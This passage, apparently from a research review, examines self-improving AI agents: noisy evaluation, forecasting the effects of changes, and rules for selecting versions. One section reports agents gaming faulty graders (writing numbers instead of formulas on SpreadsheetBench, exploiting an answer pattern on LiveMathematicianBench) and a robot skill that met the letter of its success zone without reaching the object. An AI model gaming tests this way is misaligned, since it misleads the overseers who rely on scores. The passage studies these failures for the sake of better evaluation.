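| AI judge, direct comparison | 49.0% | 57.6% |

No selector did better than chance. The figures in the last column are much less certain than those in the middle one. The 62.1%, for instance, has a margin of error of 43 points, so it doesn't show that selecting by results is worse than accepting skills at random.

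Poor results were likely with so little evidence. If one skill succeeds on a task 55% of the time and another 45%, a selector that compares one attempt with each and guesses when they tie will pick the better skill only 55% of the time. The AI judge had more evidence because it read the full record of the attempt, but it wasn't told whether the attempt had succeeded. It was a DeepSeek model of moderate strength, and a stronger judge might do better. The experiment covered only Terminal-Bench.

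### Progress that disappears on a second test

The researchers then re-examined full runs of SkillOpt-Lite and GEPA, eight for each method with each of two models. During these runs, the system scored each version on one attempt at each of 18 tasks. By these scores, the agents improved by 6.9 to 9.0 points. When the researchers tested the same versions eight times on the same tasks, the change ranged from −3.2 to +0.4 points.

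Separate runs also diverged. They all began with the same agent, so τ started at zero. By the last round it had reached about 2 to 5 points, as large as many of the published differences between methods.

If noisy selection causes the stalling, less noise should allow more progress. The researchers tested this by running SkillOpt-Lite 16 times with 16 attempts per task at every selection step. The average final score rose from 61.4% with single attempts to 64.4%, and the best run's score rose from 64.8% to 72.7%. With single attempts, an ordinary version would sometimes score about 80% by luck. Later versions then had to beat that score, and the run would stall within four rounds.

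This is the most direct evidence for the hypothesis, because only the amount of testing changed. But the average improvement was only 3 points with 16 times as much testing, so noise was probably not the only thing limiting the agents.

The problem should be milder when tests give the same result every time. A system that evolves a program and scores it by its speed or output can avoid most evaluation noise. The researchers note reports of steady gains from such systems, but did not test any.

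### Large gains from scoring shortcuts

Some self-improvement methods have reported gains of 10 to 40 points, which even a noisy test can detect. *The Resolution Hypothesis* traces most of these gains to faults in the scoring. The researchers examined 12 benchmarks with three models. For ten of them, they read the evolved instructions, wrote down the one rule that seemed most responsible for the gain, and added only that rule to the starting agent. In the 27 cases where the reported gain exceeded 3 points, the single rule recovered a median of 90% of the gain.

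On SpreadsheetBench, the grading software treated any cell with a formula as empty, so telling the agent to write numbers instead of formulas raised its score by 26 to 40 points. In LiveMathematicianBench, a multiple-choice test, 85 questions include an option saying that another option is correct but a stronger result can be proved. That option is the right answer every time, so an agent can learn to pick it without doing any mathematics.

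When the researchers repaired the scoring and regraded the same agents, the median gain fell from 17.6 points to 0.8. This drop applies to only eight of the 12 benchmarks, because the researchers found no scoring faults in the other four.

Shortcuts pass a noisy selector because they help on most tasks at once. Every SkillOpt-Lite run with one small GPT model found the SpreadsheetBench trick when it added about 30 points. Under the repaired scoring, it added only about 6 points, or two or three of the 39 validation tasks, and two of 12 final versions used it.

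Some gains were real. On HotpotQA, where each question requires several articles, GEPA's prompts still added 5.5 to 7.6 points after the repair because they helped the agent find the right articles. On ALFWorld, two methods that rewrite an agent's code raised the scores of two models by 16 to 32 points. The starting agent kept only its last two steps in memory, and one run gained 29 points by changing that setting alone. Loops can therefore recognise a large enough improvement, but the score does not show whether the agent has become more capable or has found a fault in the test.

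Robots can also exploit faults in a test. *What Stops Recursive Self-Improvement in Robotics?* (2026) describes a skill for approaching objects that learned to stop within a millimetre of the edge of the zone that counted as success, where the robot's arm could not reach the object. Noise was also a problem over the study's 123 rounds. When the researchers repeated paired trials in which one version had succeeded and the other had failed, nearly half of the differences did not recur.

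### Forecasting results before a test

Better forecasts might reduce the need for tests. Xie, Xu and Jiang (2026), in *Predict Before You Modify*, added a forecasting program to HyperAgents, the self-improvement system described earlier. Each round works as follows:

1. The usual rule picks a parent, which proposes a change to its own code.
2. The forecasting program gives a language model the proposed change, the parent's code and results, and the records of earlier changes. For each coding task, the model estimates the probability that the new agent will solve it, submit a faulty solution, fail to finish or submit nothing.
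3. The program averages the chances of success to get a forecast score, and corrects it for any tendency to be too high or too low in the past.
4. If the result is below the parent's score, the parent sees the task-by-task forecast and may revise the change once.
5. The system tests the new agent whatever the forecast, and records the forecast next to the result.

Every five rounds, the current parent also proposes an update to the forecasting program, based on its past errors. The system tries the update on the next five changes and adopts it only if its task forecasts are more accurate and its forecasts of the overall score are no worse.

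In one round, an edit to a prompt left text outside its quotation marks, which would have crashed the agent. The forecast gave every task an 88% chance of not finishing. The parent then fixed the quotation marks, and the new agent solved 11 tasks.

The main coding experiment had five runs of 40 rounds for each method. The starting agent solved 16.27% of 166 new Polyglot tasks. The best agents from HyperAgents improved on this by a median of 5.42 percentage points, or nine tasks. With forecasts, the median improvement was 13.25 percentage points, or 22 tasks.

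However, the runs with forecasts used about 3.4 times as many tokens. Xie and colleagues compared the methods during the search by averaging the best score found so far over the whole run. After 40 rounds, this average was 30.6% with forecasts and 21.0% without, a relative advantage of about 46%. With equal token budgets, the relative advantage shrank to 10.9%. They do not report results on new tasks for equal budgets.

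### What the forecasts contributed

Comparing four variants of the system helps separate the benefit of forecasting from that of a second try. The best-so-far figures for the middle three rows are calculated from the differences Xie and colleagues report.

| Method | Best score so far, averaged over the run | Average score of new agents | Tokens per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| HyperAgents, no revision | 21.0% | 17.0% | 49 million |
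| Revise every change, no forecast | 26.2% | 29.3% | 139 million |
| Revise every change, with forecast | 28.9% | 36.5% | 208 million |
| Revise if forecast is low, forecaster never updated | 27.9% | 28.3% | 135 million |
| Revise if forecast is low, forecaster updated | 30.6% | 29.5% | 170 million |

Asking the parent to reconsider every change, with no forecast, raised the average score of new agents from 17.0% to 29.3%. Most of the full system's improvement on that measure therefore came from the second try. The forecast does seem to make revisions more useful, since revising every change with a forecast produced the best new agents.

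There is less evidence that the forecast identifies which changes to revise. The full system revised a median of 27 changes out of 40. Xie and colleagues did not compare this with revising 27 changes chosen at random, which would be the natural test. The trigger also uses little data, because the parent's score it relies on comes from only ten tasks. A parent with a 30% chance of succeeding at each task would score at least 40% about a third of the time.

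The forecasts became somewhat more accurate with experience. Proposed updates to the forecaster were more accurate than the current version in 19 of 28 comparisons on later changes. A result this strong would happen about 4% of the time if updates made no difference. On a fixed set of early changes, the final forecasters had 8.7% to 24.4% less error than the original ones, though they may have learned from some of those same changes.

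Like the models in *RPRA*, a forecaster can reduce its error by learning which tasks are hard, without getting any better at judging changes. One update did this by adding each task's past success rate to the forecast. But in experiments on reviewing papers and training simulated robots, showing the forecaster the proposed change reduced its error by about 16%, so the forecasts did depend partly on the change. That comparison covered only 15 changes. Xie and colleagues do not report how well the forecasts ranked changes by how much each one improved the agent.

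A forecaster's learning may carry over to other subjects. Xie and colleagues took a forecaster that had evolved on paper reviews and robots and used it with new agents that graded mathematical proofs. On 100 new proofs, median accuracy was 4 points higher than with a new forecaster and 8 points higher than with HyperAgents alone. All five runs used the same transferred forecaster, so they don't show whether another would have transferred as well.

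### Reading results from five runs

The formula in *The Resolution Hypothesis* gives a rough estimate of the smallest difference that a comparison with five runs per method has an 80% chance of detecting. That difference is about 1.77 times the typical variation of a single run. The typical variation on the study's four benchmarks is 1.7 to 4.1 points, so the smallest difference is about 3.0 to 7.3 points.

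The 7.8-point gap between 13.25 and 5.42 points would be detectable if single runs varied by 4.4 points or less, but they may vary more. The study did not include Polyglot, but on other benchmarks the scores of some methods that rewrite an agent's code varied by 8 to 12 points between runs. The result is promising but needs more runs, ideally with equal budgets.

The differences between the variants are too small to distinguish from chance with five runs. The full system led the other three revision methods by 1.7 to 4.4 points on the best-so-far measure, but all three 95% intervals include zero. The interval for its lead over revising every change without a forecast runs from −6.5 to +9.3 points. With equal budgets, the leads shrink to between 0.9 and 1.2 points. The transferred forecaster's 4-point advantage is only four proofs out of 100, so it could easily be chance too.

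These results don't show that forecasting is useless, because a comparison that cannot detect a 4-point benefit cannot rule one out either.

### Agents that rewrite their own selection rule

In the main experiments in *Hyperagents*, people wrote the rule for choosing parent agents. An additional experiment let the agents write it. The system began by choosing parents at random, and each new agent could change the rule along with the rest of its code. The researchers compared this method with always choosing at random and with the hand-made rule, running each five times on reviewing papers and designing goals for simulated robots. The starting agent scored 0.030 out of 1 on the final test.

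| Parent-selection rule | Final test score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.428 | 0.407 to 0.432 |
| Written by the agents | 0.491 | 0.387 to 0.512 |
| Hand-made | 0.532 | 0.384 to 0.586 |

None of the differences was statistically significant, so the order could be different with more runs.

In every run, the agents rediscovered a standard solution to the bandit problem, known as the upper confidence bound. It adds a bonus to the score of any agent that has had few children:

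priority = score + w × √( ln(total children + 1) / (own children + 1) )

The weight w sets how much the system explores. Suppose there are ten children in total and w is 0.1. An agent that scores 0.60 and has eight children gets a priority of 0.652, while one that scores 0.50 and has none gets 0.655, so the second becomes the next parent. Later rules also gave bonuses to agents that were new or different, and some increased exploration when progress slowed.

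The researchers think the agents' rules did worse than the hand-made one because they were complicated and sensitive to their settings. The design of the experiment may also have made good rules hard to find. Each round used the rule written by the newest agent, good or bad. A rule affects which agents come later but not the test score of the agent that wrote it, so the system had no direct way to tell whether a new rule was an improvement.

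The reported rules rely on scores, numbers of children and similar records. The experiment therefore shows that agents can reinvent known ways of balancing exploration and exploitation. It does not test whether an agent can tell from another agent's code that the other agent has more potential than its score suggests.

### What developers can do, and what it costs

The simplest precaution is to test a promising version again before building on it. Averaging 16 attempts improved the final agents but took 16 times as much testing. ZayxShawn proposes a rule that needs fewer tests because it stops as soon as the evidence is strong enough. It runs the current version and the new one on the same problems and ignores those where both succeed or both fail. The system starts with a stake of 1, multiplies it by 1.5 whenever only the new version succeeds, and halves it whenever only the current one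 does. It accepts the new version if the stake reaches 20, which takes eight wins in a row, or ten wins with one loss.

This limits the chance of accepting a change that doesn't help to 5%. In the experiments with small models, the rule accepted almost no useless changes and used about 18% fewer tests than keeping every higher score. However, it misses small gains. If a new version is tested on 40 problems and solves four that the old one failed but fails two that the old one solved, it has gained 5 points, but its stake is only about 1.3. The 5% also applies to each decision separately, so 100 useless proposals could still lead to about five mistakes. In another study, described earlier, stricter acceptance rules did slightly worse than keeping the higher score.

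Keeping old versions lets a system avoid decisions it cannot yet make reliably. In the *Hyperagents* experiments, many of the paths to the best agent passed through versions with lower scores. Storing these versions takes almost no resources, but exploring them requires more testing. When the system chose parents at random, it produced many weak agents, each of which still needed a test. A larger archive also spreads a fixed number of tests over more agents, which makes each score noisier.

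A system can also combine alternatives without scoring them. In *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents*, Ren, Rong and colleagues (2026) had an agent make several separate changes to the same parent, compare the resulting code, and write one descendant from the compatible parts. The system checked only that the descendant ran properly. On 60 software tasks, the score rose from 60.0% to 85.6%. The Darwin Gödel Machine reached 86.7% and the Huxley-Gödel Machine 88.3%, both less than two tasks ahead, but they took 8.8 and 3.2 times as long. This supports the view that noisy scores add little to selection, and suggests that better proposals can improve an agent a great deal without selection. The risk is that a change can run properly and still make the agent worse.

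Recording a forecast for every change adds little work if the system is going to test the new version anyway. In AHE, the method from *Agentic Harness Engineering* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026), each edit comes with a list of the tasks it should fix and those it might break. After the next round of tests, the system compares the list with the results and reverses edits that did not work. Lin and colleagues found the predictions reliable for fixes "but blind to regressions". A developer therefore cannot rely on an agent's own warnings and still has to test tasks that the agent used to solve. Using forecasts to trigger revisions, as Xie and colleagues do, takes far more computation because it requires extra calls to the model.

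AHE also shows why a single run is not enough. In one ten-round run of about 32 hours, its score on Terminal-Bench rose from 69.7% to 77.0%. The higher figure is the score of the best version, selected on the same 89 tasks that guided the changes. *The Resolution Hypothesis* tested AHE eight times with each of three other models, over five rounds and on separate tasks. On average, the score fell by 4.1 and 0.8 points with two of the models and rose by 4.8 points with the third.

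Developers can learn more from a failed run if they test proposing and selecting separately. They can test a proposer by generating a fixed pool of versions and measuring how good the best ones are, and test a selector by checking which versions it picks from a pool they have already measured. The two pools in *The Resolution Hypothesis* took 16,000 and about 9,700 attempts, but developers can use the same pool to compare any number of selectors, including a model that forecasts each version's score from its text alone.

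Measuring an agent's behaviour can help to explain its score. The researchers counted how often an agent ran its checks in a way that would reveal a failure, and this measure had 13 to 57 times less noise variance than the final pass or fail. It can show that a change has altered an agent's behaviour even when the score is too noisy to show an effect. It can't replace the score, because an agent that checks its work more carefully does not necessarily solve more tasks.
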